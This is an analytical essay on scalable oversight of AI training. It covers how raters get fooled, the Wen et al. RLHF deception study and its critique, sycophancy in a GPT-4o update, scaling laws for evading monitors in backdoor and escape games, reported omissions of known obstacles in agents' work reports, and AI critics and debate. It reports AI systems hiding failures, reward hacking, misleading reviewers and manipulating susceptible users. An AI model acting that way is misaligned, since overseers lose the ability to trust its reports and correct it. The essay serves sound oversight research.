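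In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. A successful CUDA installation earns 10 points, and a failed one loses 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off. A failure then leaves no trace in the log and loses a further $r$ points, because the user dislikes hidden errors. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater assigns probability $h$ to a hidden failure and $1-h$ to the agent having skipped the step, which earns 0 points.

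The rater therefore values a silent log at $-h(5+r)$ and a visible error at −5. Hiding failures looks better when

$$h < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If $r$ is 5, the threshold is 50%, so a rater who thinks there is a 40% chance that silence means a hidden failure will still train the agent to hide its failures.

A rater can be too suspicious. When CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the agent should skip it. But a rater whose suspicion is above the threshold penalizes silence so heavily that the agent tries the installation anyway, probably fails, and reports the failure.

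In another example, no level of trust from the rater produces the right behaviour. The rater wants the agent to install NumPy, a Python library, without printing a long report. By default, a successful installation leaves no message. Suppose that installation succeeds 90% of the time and that reading the report carries a one-point penalty. If the rater thinks silence means success more than 70% of the time, the agent learns to skip the installation and take the credit. If the rater is less trusting, the agent learns to print the report.

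These examples are tiny, and the raters in Lang and colleagues' experiments were simulated, but the examples help to distinguish the four measures in the practical position. Hiring a more expert rater doesn't help here, because the rater is already competent. More time helps only if the rater uses it to look at something beyond the log, such as the installed software.

A developer could also correct for what raters can't see. When Lang and colleagues gave the training process an exact description of the rater's beliefs, it produced the best behaviour in three of four test cases, while ordinary RLHF produced it in none. In practice nobody has such a description, and some judgements are ambiguous even with one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests using large AI models to help represent what raters believe. That might work, but the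 developer would depend on AI to interpret the human feedback.

### Oversight as a contest

How quickly a fixed overseer falls behind depends on whether general ability makes a model better at evading oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch the other, the Houdini. They gave each model an Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them predicts who will win:

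$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

$E_G$ and $E_H$ are the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings in that game. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by their Elo on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once it plays perfectly. A simple counting game fitted this pattern, and they applied the same pattern to four games closer to real oversight.

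| Game | Guard's task | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Oversight success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Rises, but more slowly than the Guard's | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side of a debate | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden flaw in a program | Rises faster than the Guard's | 10.0% |
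| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates are for a form of recursive oversight in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues calculated each rate using the number of steps that worked best. A single step was one of the options, so a fixed overseer with the same starting ability would do no better in their model. Even the result for Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

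The third column is more relevant to a fixed overseer. If a Houdini gains one point of skill at the game for every point of general ability, a 400-point rise in general ability cuts the Guard's odds of winning to a tenth, for example from even odds to a 9% chance. If it gains half a point, the same rise takes the Guard from even odds to a 24% chance. If its skill is flat, the Guard's odds don't change. On these results, a fixed overseer would fall behind in Mafia and Backdoor Code, but not in Debate or Wargames.

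In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. So a large gap in general ability doesn't always mean a large gap in the ability to avoid detection.

All of these figures are rough. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so Engels and colleagues could not test a gap as wide as 400, and the success rates assume that the straight lines continue beyond the tested range. The researchers told the models to deceive, which may not bring out the same skill as training them to deceive would. Both the Guards and the Houdinis were models from early 2025 or before, far weaker than those available now.

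### Whether judging is easier than producing

Optimists about human oversight often reply that a rater doesn't need to match the model, because judging work is easier than doing it. Leike calls this "a very general principle" in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said a little more cautiously that it holds for many of the tasks people care about, including alignment research.

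Some mathematical answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of a large number can be extremely hard, but checking them only requires multiplying them together and quickly testing that each is prime. For some optimisation problems, a solver can supply a certificate that lets anyone confirm that no better solution exists.

But these examples come from a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy the answers are to check, so they are poor evidence about other tasks. A single input that breaks a program is enough to show it has a security hole, but showing it has none takes an argument that covers every possible input. A programmer can also stick to methods they understand well, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the programmer chose.

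The Qwen Team argue that for coding agents, producing a sophisticated solution has become easier than checking it reliably, although checking is usually the easier task. One of their reasons is that people can't fully state what they want in advance, and often discover a requirement only when they see a solution that breaks it. They conclude that no fixed reward can stay effective as the model improves.

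This objection to human experts is weaker than it may appear. The Qwen Team say that a good check should be cheap enough to use at scale, faithful to what people want, and hard to exploit. They say expert review is faithful and hard to exploit, and fault it only on scale. That is close to Shlegeris's view that oversight is a matter of cost and that a rater can often catch up by spending more. The Qwen Team's own results also show how much a better check can achieve. After they filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored what the agents did as well as the code they submitted, the share of tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three benchmarks, and the share they solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

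If judging an answer is easier than producing it by some fixed margin, a rater can keep up with a more capable model until the model's lead exceeds that margin. For most tasks, then, the relative ease of judging only delays the point at which a fixed rater falls behind. The exceptions are tasks where the difficulty of checking doesn't depend on the producer's ability. For example, a rater can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, which takes the same effort no matter who found them, so a fixed rater never falls behind on that task.

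Raters can also compensate by rejecting anything they aren't convinced is right. Suppose that the raters of the later model in the first table become so strict that $t$ falls from 90% to 40% and $f$ from 60% to 5%. The wrong share of approved outputs drops from 7% to 1.4%, and $t-f$ rises slightly, from 0.30 to 0.35. But, as Christiano warned, they also reject most of the good work. Strictness also lowers the tipping point. A persuasive error now beats a correct output if its approval rate is above 40%, rather than 90%, so strict raters are safe only if they are strict about every kind of error.

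### Replacing the raters

A developer can replace its raters with better ones, and the practical position is largely a plan to do so. Each upgrade lowers $f$ for a while, but the developer eventually runs out of better people to hire. From then on, the fixed raters are the best available experts, using the best methods for combining their judgements.

Upgrading the rater may also help least with the strongest models, where the developer needs it most. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o as a judge with a much weaker seven-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o was clearly more useful for filtering weak models' answers, but its advantage shrank as the models producing the answers got stronger, because neither judge caught many of the stronger models' errors. It is unknown whether a similar jump in human expertise would do better, and both judges were much weaker than the best models of 2026.

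Raters can also improve by learning how a particular model behaves. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly what the model tends to do would judge its behaviour correctly on average, even when seeing only part of it. In the CUDA example, raters who find out that the agent hides errors will become more suspicious of silent logs, and once their suspicion passes the threshold, hiding errors no longer gives the agent an advantage. A developer who audits outputs and tells the raters about each new trick therefore doesn't have fully fixed raters. This works only for tricks that someone has found, and the raters have to learn them at least as fast as training produces new ones.

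### Whether better models are more honest

A more capable model might exploit its raters less. The step-by-step argument doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what training rewards, and a model's behaviour also depends on what it learned beforehand and how much training it gets.

*SpecBench* (2026) offers some encouragement, because more capable models tended to do less reward hacking, meaning success at the test without success at the task. Coding agents built software from a specification and could check it against visible tests. The benchmark then scored the software on hidden tests and measured reward hacking by the gap between the two scores. More capable models had smaller gaps, apparently because they built software that worked as a whole, while weaker ones wrote brittle code for individual tests. Even the strongest models had some gap. Longer tasks may increase reward hacking,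 since Zhang cites research on long coding tasks in which the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

A smaller shortfall doesn't necessarily mean a model is more honest. A stronger model may take fewer shortcuts simply because it can do the work, as the comparison with honest attempts would predict, and it might take them again on a task it can't do. Strong and weak models both scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so those tests couldn't separate good software from bad. The improvement showed up only on tests the agents couldn't see.

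## Whether training teaches models to mislead their raters

Wen and colleagues ran the main experiment on whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch, and concluded that it does. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Other researchers later found faults in the experiment's training that change how its result should be interpreted.

### The experiment with human raters

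Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. Each task had its own small model with seven billion parameters.

The models were trained on three reward signals. For reading, a task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about similar passages, and a general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena visitors. For programming, the reward was based on the two simplest tests.

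The readers were 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programmers were ten students, who had ten minutes per program. Wen and colleagues had dropped 20 other people after a trial round, some for agreeing blindly with the model and others for careless work or verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

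| Training reward | Change in approval | Rater error | False approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the models barely improved at the tasks. When the model had been trained with the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more often than chance. The false-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

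The first two columns also show roughly where the extra approvals went. Let $W$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved, and $C$ the share that are correct and approved. Approval is $W + C$. Rater error is $W$ plus the correct outputs that raters reject. If accuracy stays the same, then

$$\Delta W = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} + \Delta\text{error}}{2}, \qquad \Delta C = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} - \Delta\text{error}}{2}$$

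In programming, $W$ rose by about 14 points and $C$ hardly moved, so almost all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reading reward, $W$ rose by about 11 points and $C$ fell by about 5, so training made the raters accept more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

Error rates rose for 71% of the readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible raters don't explain the increase. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

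The raters' comments suggest how the outputs fooled them. Before training, the reading model often argued for one answer and then for the other, or made up evidence unrelated to its claim. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas earlier ones typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied on their tests instead of following the logic. In one case, the rater accepted a program from the trained model that passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The program written before training for the same problem passed 58.3% but often failed the first test a rater wrote.

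As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards based on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and false approval rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem. The control is harder to interpret for the reading task, because that model's explanations were unconvincing and raters often chose "unsure", which counted as not approving.

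### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend this work and began by re-running the code for the reading task with the general reward. The reward again rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which made them suspicious enough to check the code.

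They found that the model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% did not contain enough to settle the question. The reward model saw none of the passage, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument.

The model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it, but an argument could still earn a higher reward by sounding better. Chandna and colleagues regard the missing text as a major bug that a company would want to fix before training, and say that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions it. The second claim is slightly unfair, since an appendix lists the reward models' inputs and the passage isn't among them. But Wen and colleagues don't discuss the omission, and a reader could easily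 mistake the set-up for ordinary RLHF.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can't take in such long texts. They also had the language model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

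Another run kept the newer model and the new instructions but removed the text again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. This result is hard to reconcile with Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, since the other changes were enough to stop it. They didn't test those changes separately. The comparison does show that the large gain in accuracy depended on the full passages.

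In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues retrained models in only one of the three settings and used no human raters. They looked for reward hacking by checking whether reward rose while accuracy fell, whereas Wen and colleagues' central finding was that people approved more of the wrong answers. That could happen even while accuracy improves, and nobody has measured how often people approve the repaired model's errors.

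Suppose raters start by approving 47% of wrong answers, as they did in the original experiment. With 51% of answers wrong, about 24% of all answers are both wrong and approved. After the repaired training, only 28% of answers are wrong, so that share would grow only if raters approved more than about 85% of the wrong answers. The repaired training almost certainly makes the product more useful, but it might also make the remaining errors more convincing, which would matter to a developer who needs honest reports.

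Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters struggled to read. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, so the programming result is more reliable than the reading results. The model's reward was unusual, though, because it used only the two easiest tests available, and the developer of a real coding model would probably run more.

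### The original authors' reply

The forum version of the re-examination includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who stand by their claim. They say they deliberately built flaws into the rewards to imitate the limited supervision that models receive in practice. They never told the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. In their view, using an exploitable reward doesn't mean they intended the resulting behaviour. They also argue that the reward models differed enough from the human raters that misleading the raters counts as an unintended result of training.

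On realism, they say popular training software often cuts long texts, and many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the leading laboratories have enough. They left the passage out of the task-specific reward model's input because people with little time can't check a long article for every answer.

That last argument is somewhat persuasive. A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a reader with three minutes could get through a fifth of it. But even a hurried reader can look up a quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do. The argument also doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model in training, since a company that wants a model to answer questions about a document will normally let it see the document.

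The dispute over whether the behaviour was "intended" matters less here than what the rewards could detect. Wen and colleagues are right that nobody asked for deception, but the training left the model little to improve except persuasion, as Chandna and colleagues point out.

### What survives

The human results still stand. The raters had the passage that the reward model lacked and a financial stake in their verdicts, yet they approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained. So when a reward doesn't distinguish true arguments from false ones, a model can learn a style of argument that also persuades people who could have checked it. This supports part of the fourth step in the widening-gap argument, because it shows that a weakness in an automatic reward can lead to errors in human judgement.

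The study no longer shows that ordinary training produces such outputs. How often it does depends on how often real rewards are assigned without the relevant evidence, as they were here. In 2026 it seems easy to give a reward model the document it needs. But a grader who reads only an agent's summary of its work, without the files or logs behind it, also lacks evidence, and this may be harder for developers to avoid when the work took many hours.

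The reading experiment is also a strange test of the rater gap, because the model usually couldn't identify the right answer, while the rater had the whole passage. If the model had an advantage, it was the information that its evidence was made up. The experiment shows that a model can mislead its raters without being more knowledgeable than they are, but it provides little evidence about how much worse the problem gets as models learn more.

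The most important limitation for the practical position is that neither study tested leading experts with ample time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary their raters' ability, and that different time limits might change the result. There is good reason to expect that more time would help on these tasks, because careful human work could settle both kinds of question. Groups of three to five people had established the correct answers to the reading questions, and people had written the full sets of program tests, all without a time limit.

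However, more time isn't enough without access to the evidence. The verdicts behind the task-specific reward came from an earlier study whose judges had no time limit and were told to do their best. According to Chandna and colleagues, those judges didn't have the full text of the story either, although they had aids such as a tool for verifying quotations. Wen and colleagues' reward model was trained on the verdicts but had neither the story nor the aids. When the model trained with that reward was wrong, it fooled readers 65% of the time. A developer who pays for patient judges can waste much of that money if the reward model lacks the evidence they used.

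Developers can't count on noticing the problem by reading a few outputs, because the same arguments may convince them too. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong outputs with a probe, but it did little better than chance. The same kind of probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### Flattery

Telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, is an easier way to win approval than making a false argument. The evidence for sycophancy also comes from more realistic training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed comparisons that people had made to train AI assistants and found that an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Both the people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes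 preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

Training can exploit a consistent weakness like this preference, because a model can agree with the user on almost any subject. But the raters usually preferred the truth, and the models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so they must have learned some of that sycophancy from the text and examples they had imitated. Wen and colleagues also point out that, in the parts of that study where people judged the answers, the prompt had told the model to deceive them. Those parts show that people can fall for such answers, but are weaker evidence that training alone makes a model write them.

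The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the company's own judgement, and it doesn't separate the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes.

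The episode gives some support to the case for expert raters. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its automatic evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. The expert testers noticed something that the evaluations and the trial missed, and the company gave their judgement too little weight.

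### Users and paid annotators

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in production systems. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from feedback from paid raters.

A user who clicks thumbs-up is usually reporting that they liked a reply, whereas developers can tell annotators to mark down flattery or check a claim before approving it. Users also have a personal stake in the conversation that annotators lack. Someone who asks whether to quit their job, for example, may enjoy hearing that the plan is brave. Developers can also test annotators on questions with known answers, pay them for accuracy and dismiss the careless ones, as Wen and colleagues did. Developers have much less control over which users leave ratings, or why.

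Users know some things that annotators don't. A programmer who has run the suggested code can report that it crashed, and a patient may learn weeks later that a chatbot's reassurance was wrong. Immediate ratings miss much of this, because users often give them before finding out whether the advice was good. A developer that collected ratings after the outcome was known would get feedback that hired experts might struggle to match.

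Wen and colleagues' general reward model learned from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who choose between replies to their own prompts, often after a minute or less. Their choices are closer to user feedback than to the work of trained annotators, which is another reason not to treat the result as conclusive about expert raters.

Carroll, one of the critics of Wen and colleagues' experiment, had earlier worked with Williams and others on *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a study of optimising directly for users' approval. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those who responded well to being manipulated. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

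An auditor who read 100 random conversations with such a model would see, on average, only two with susceptible users. The other 98 would look fine however carefully the auditor read them. Paid annotators who write their own prompts might never see the behaviour. The users were simulated by language models, though, and real people may be harder for the model to read or may complain more.

OpenAI continued to use user feedback after the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router, a component that decides which model should answer each request. The router learned continuously from signals including how often users preferred a response, when they switched models, and measured correctness. OpenAI also reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy. This suggests that a developer can at least partly offset the incentive to please users with other signals, provided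 those signals can detect the fault.

### Omitted obstacles in GPT-6.2 Astra

More recent models do much of their work as agents, where the equivalent of a persuasive wrong answer is a misleading report about that work. For example, an agent that lacked the password to run a program's tests might describe the new code without mentioning that it never ran the tests.

OpenAI found more of this behaviour in the models it released on November 17, 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the behaviour in a section titled "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, as quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Because the obstacles were known, omitting them is a failure of honesty and not just an incomplete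 report.

The argument about fixed raters predicts this behaviour if raters tend to approve reports that leave out bad news. But a comparison between two models doesn't show that rater error caused it. The reward might have come from an automatic test that didn't check the report, or from an AI grader with the kind of weakness that models exploit in rubric-based training. The newer models may also have learned the behaviour by imitating examples.

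Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes a related case with an equally uncertain cause. OpenAI abandoned the model before its planned October release, partly because it was dishonest with testers about what it had and hadn't done. The company said it would investigate the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The cancellation shows that testing for a particular kind of dishonesty can catch it before release, whatever produced it.

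Some of the change in GPT-6.2 could also come from the tests. OpenAI explains in *How we measure alignment* that models increasingly recognise artificial obstacles, and may then behave differently from how they would in real work. The measured rate could therefore be too high or too low. A recent OpenAI study found that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, so comparing the two models' rates takes some care.

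The newest models do not cheat more in every respect. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan that gave agents chances to pass a check without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested, while several models from other companies did so more than 10% of the time. A model that cheats less often can still be less forthcoming about what went wrong, because an agent that has honestly tried and failed has a new reason to hide the failure.

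OpenAI could test whether raters are responsible for the omissions by looking at training reports from tasks where the agent met an obstacle. It could compare the approval rate of reports that disclosed the obstacle with that of reports that didn't. If raters approved the reports that omitted it more often, the company could retrain the agent with raters who also see its logs, and check whether the omissions become rarer. This would distinguish rater error from the other explanations and show how much of the problem better-informed raters can fix.

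## What AI help adds to a human rater

Raters can get some of the information they lack from logs, and some from an AI system, usually called a critic, that looks for faults on their behalf.

### Three ways to review a long code change

Suppose an AI agent submits 2,000 lines of new code for an insurer's billing system, and the agent's developer wants a judgement of the code to use in training. An expert programmer could review the code alone, or with a list of suspected faults from one AI critic. In a recursive scheme, the developer would also train the next critic on judgements people made with the current critic's help, so that the critics improve along with the agent.

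| Arrangement | Cost | What it can catch | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | About $888 for eight hours | Faults that the expert can find in that time | The expert's skill and care |
| Expert with one critic | The expert's time, a little computing, and time spent on false alarms | Also faults that the critic finds and the expert can confirm | Also that the expert checks the critic's claims and isn't reassured by its silence |
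| Recursive scheme | The same for each review, plus training and testing every new critic | Possibly faults that only a critic as capable as the agent could find | Also that mistakes by earlier critics haven't carried over into later ones |

Reviewers rarely get eight hours to check one code change. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an analysis of programmers' online discussions, mentions a team whose six reviewers received 30 changes a day. If they did nothing else in an eight-hour day, each reviewer would have 96 minutes per change. Other reviewers refuse to look at any change longer than 500 lines.

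An AI critic can read 2,000 lines of code in minutes, but it may not know the conventions of the field the code is written for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs in code that looks correct but breaks such a convention. The reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of these bugs, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. In one case, the code divided an annual insurance premium by a fixed 365 days, but the convention was to count the actual days. A programmer who had worked in insurance might spot that bug immediately.

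### The first experiments

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. One set of questions came from specialist exams. The other was about stories of around 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes per question.

| Questions | People alone | Model alone, best method | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist exams | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
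| Stories | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

On average, people working with the model did better than either alone. But these averages leave out one of the five participants on each task, who did far better than the others without help (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories). Bowman and colleagues reasonably excluded these participants because the study was about people who lack the knowledge or skill a task requires. Their scores are still relevant to a developer choosing between better raters and AI help, because the best person working alone beat the average person with the model by about 9 points on the exams and 12 on the stories. With only five people per task and some possibility of cheating, these results are only suggestive.

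The model also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. They sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

OpenAI then tested a critic on code from its own training data. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write code reviews. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should mention. The contractors then ranked reviews of that code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT the way developers use rankings of answers to train a chatbot.

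The comparison group came from the contractors who rated ChatGPT's outputs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's, so the contractors mainly helped by removing false alarms.

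Better raters might have closed some of the gap. McAleese and colleagues attribute it mostly to the contractors' short reviews, and then to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries. They are sure that some people could outperform the critic.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the report agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no report lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. Some of the difference may come from raters believing the critic too easily.

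The code in these tests was short and never spanned several files, unlike the insurer's 2,000 lines. McAleese and colleagues also did not train a coding model on the assisted reviews, so they could only assume that catching more bugs would produce a better model. They call critique the first step of recursive reward modelling.

### Recent studies with human raters

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested AI assistance on a current rating job at Google DeepMind, checking facts in answers from its Gemini models. Paid raters and an AI fact-checker judged the same 1,918 sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the average rater 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority view of several raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' majority view for those sentences and the AI's judgment for the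 rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters different parts of the AI's work on the 280 hard sentences. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did no worse when it was wrong. Shah and colleagues had warned that a rater given a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

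With this evidence-only help, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Part of the gain probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the average unaided rater scored 82.7%, and combining unaided raters with the AI gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

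A simple calculation shows how help can become harmful. Let $h$ be the share of faults that a rater finds alone, $c$ the share of the remaining faults that the rater finds thanks to the critic, and $o$ the share of faults the rater would have found alone but now misses because of it. The rater then finds

$$h + (1-h)\,c - h\,o$$

Suppose that $c$ is 30% and $o$ is 10%. A rater who finds half the faults alone will find 60% with the critic, but one who finds 80% alone will find only 78%. Any rater who finds more than 75% alone will find fewer with the critic. In practice, $c$ and $o$ will vary with the rater's skill, but the calculation suggests that developers should test assistance on the raters they employ. It also suggests that the critic helps more as a model's faults get harder for people to find, provided it can still find them.

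Help with searching documents has produced clearer gains. In California, a debt collector can win a case by default if the debtor doesn't respond, but a court must first check that the paperwork meets certain requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. A random half also saw an AI system's recommendations, with links to the relevant passages in the files. Averaged across requirements, these students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than the others.

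The study also gives the two rates that matter most in training, here for accepting a case.

| Kind of defect | Defective cases | Sound cases accepted (*t*), alone and with AI | Defective cases accepted (*f*), alone and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should block the judgment | 11 | 82%, 91% | 27%, 18% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 93%, 91% | 39%, 6% |
| Needs an amended filing | 44 | 69%, 82% | 14%, 11% |

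Assistance lowered $f$ for every kind of defect, though in the first row the improvement was only one case. The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but accepted a few in cases that unaided students judged correctly. The task suited this kind of help because a student could check a quotation against the file in seconds, whereas a critic's claim that two parts of a large program interact badly may take hours to check.

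Debate could help where a single assistant would mislead the rater. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about an unfamiliar scientific topic. Participants chose between two statements, read AI arguments and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with one AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% and a single adviser left it at about 60%.

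These results favour debate over a one-sided adviser, but 57.6% accuracy is close to guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised it to 65.3%, which would still be a poor training signal. Style can also sway the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that devices such as jargon and faulty logic moved people's choices 8.6 points towards the side that used them.

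### Where AI judges and people diverge

People and AI judges make different mistakes, which is one reason for a developer to keep human raters even when an AI judge is more accurate than the average rater, as it was in Jain and colleagues' study.

Arnal and colleagues had an AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, grade all the business answers in EuroExec with the same instruments as their experts. On the five general qualities, the judge gave the strongest model, Fable 5, an average of 4.54, compared with the experts' 4.14. It gave the weakest, Mistral Large, 2.72, compared with the experts' 3.04. On the checklists, the judge and the experts nearly agreed about Fable 5 (61.0% and 61.9% of requirements met), but the judge was stricter with every other model.

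DeepSeek had made none of the six models, so the judge wasn't favouring its own work, unlike the graders in Pombal and colleagues' study. It mostly exaggerated the differences between models and ranked them in the same order as the experts. Such exaggeration may do little harm in training that only compares answers to the same prompt, since it doesn't change which answer scores higher. It matters more when a developer is deciding whether a model is good enough for professional use, because this judge was most generous to the best model. Arnal and colleagues tested only one AI judge, and others may behave differently.

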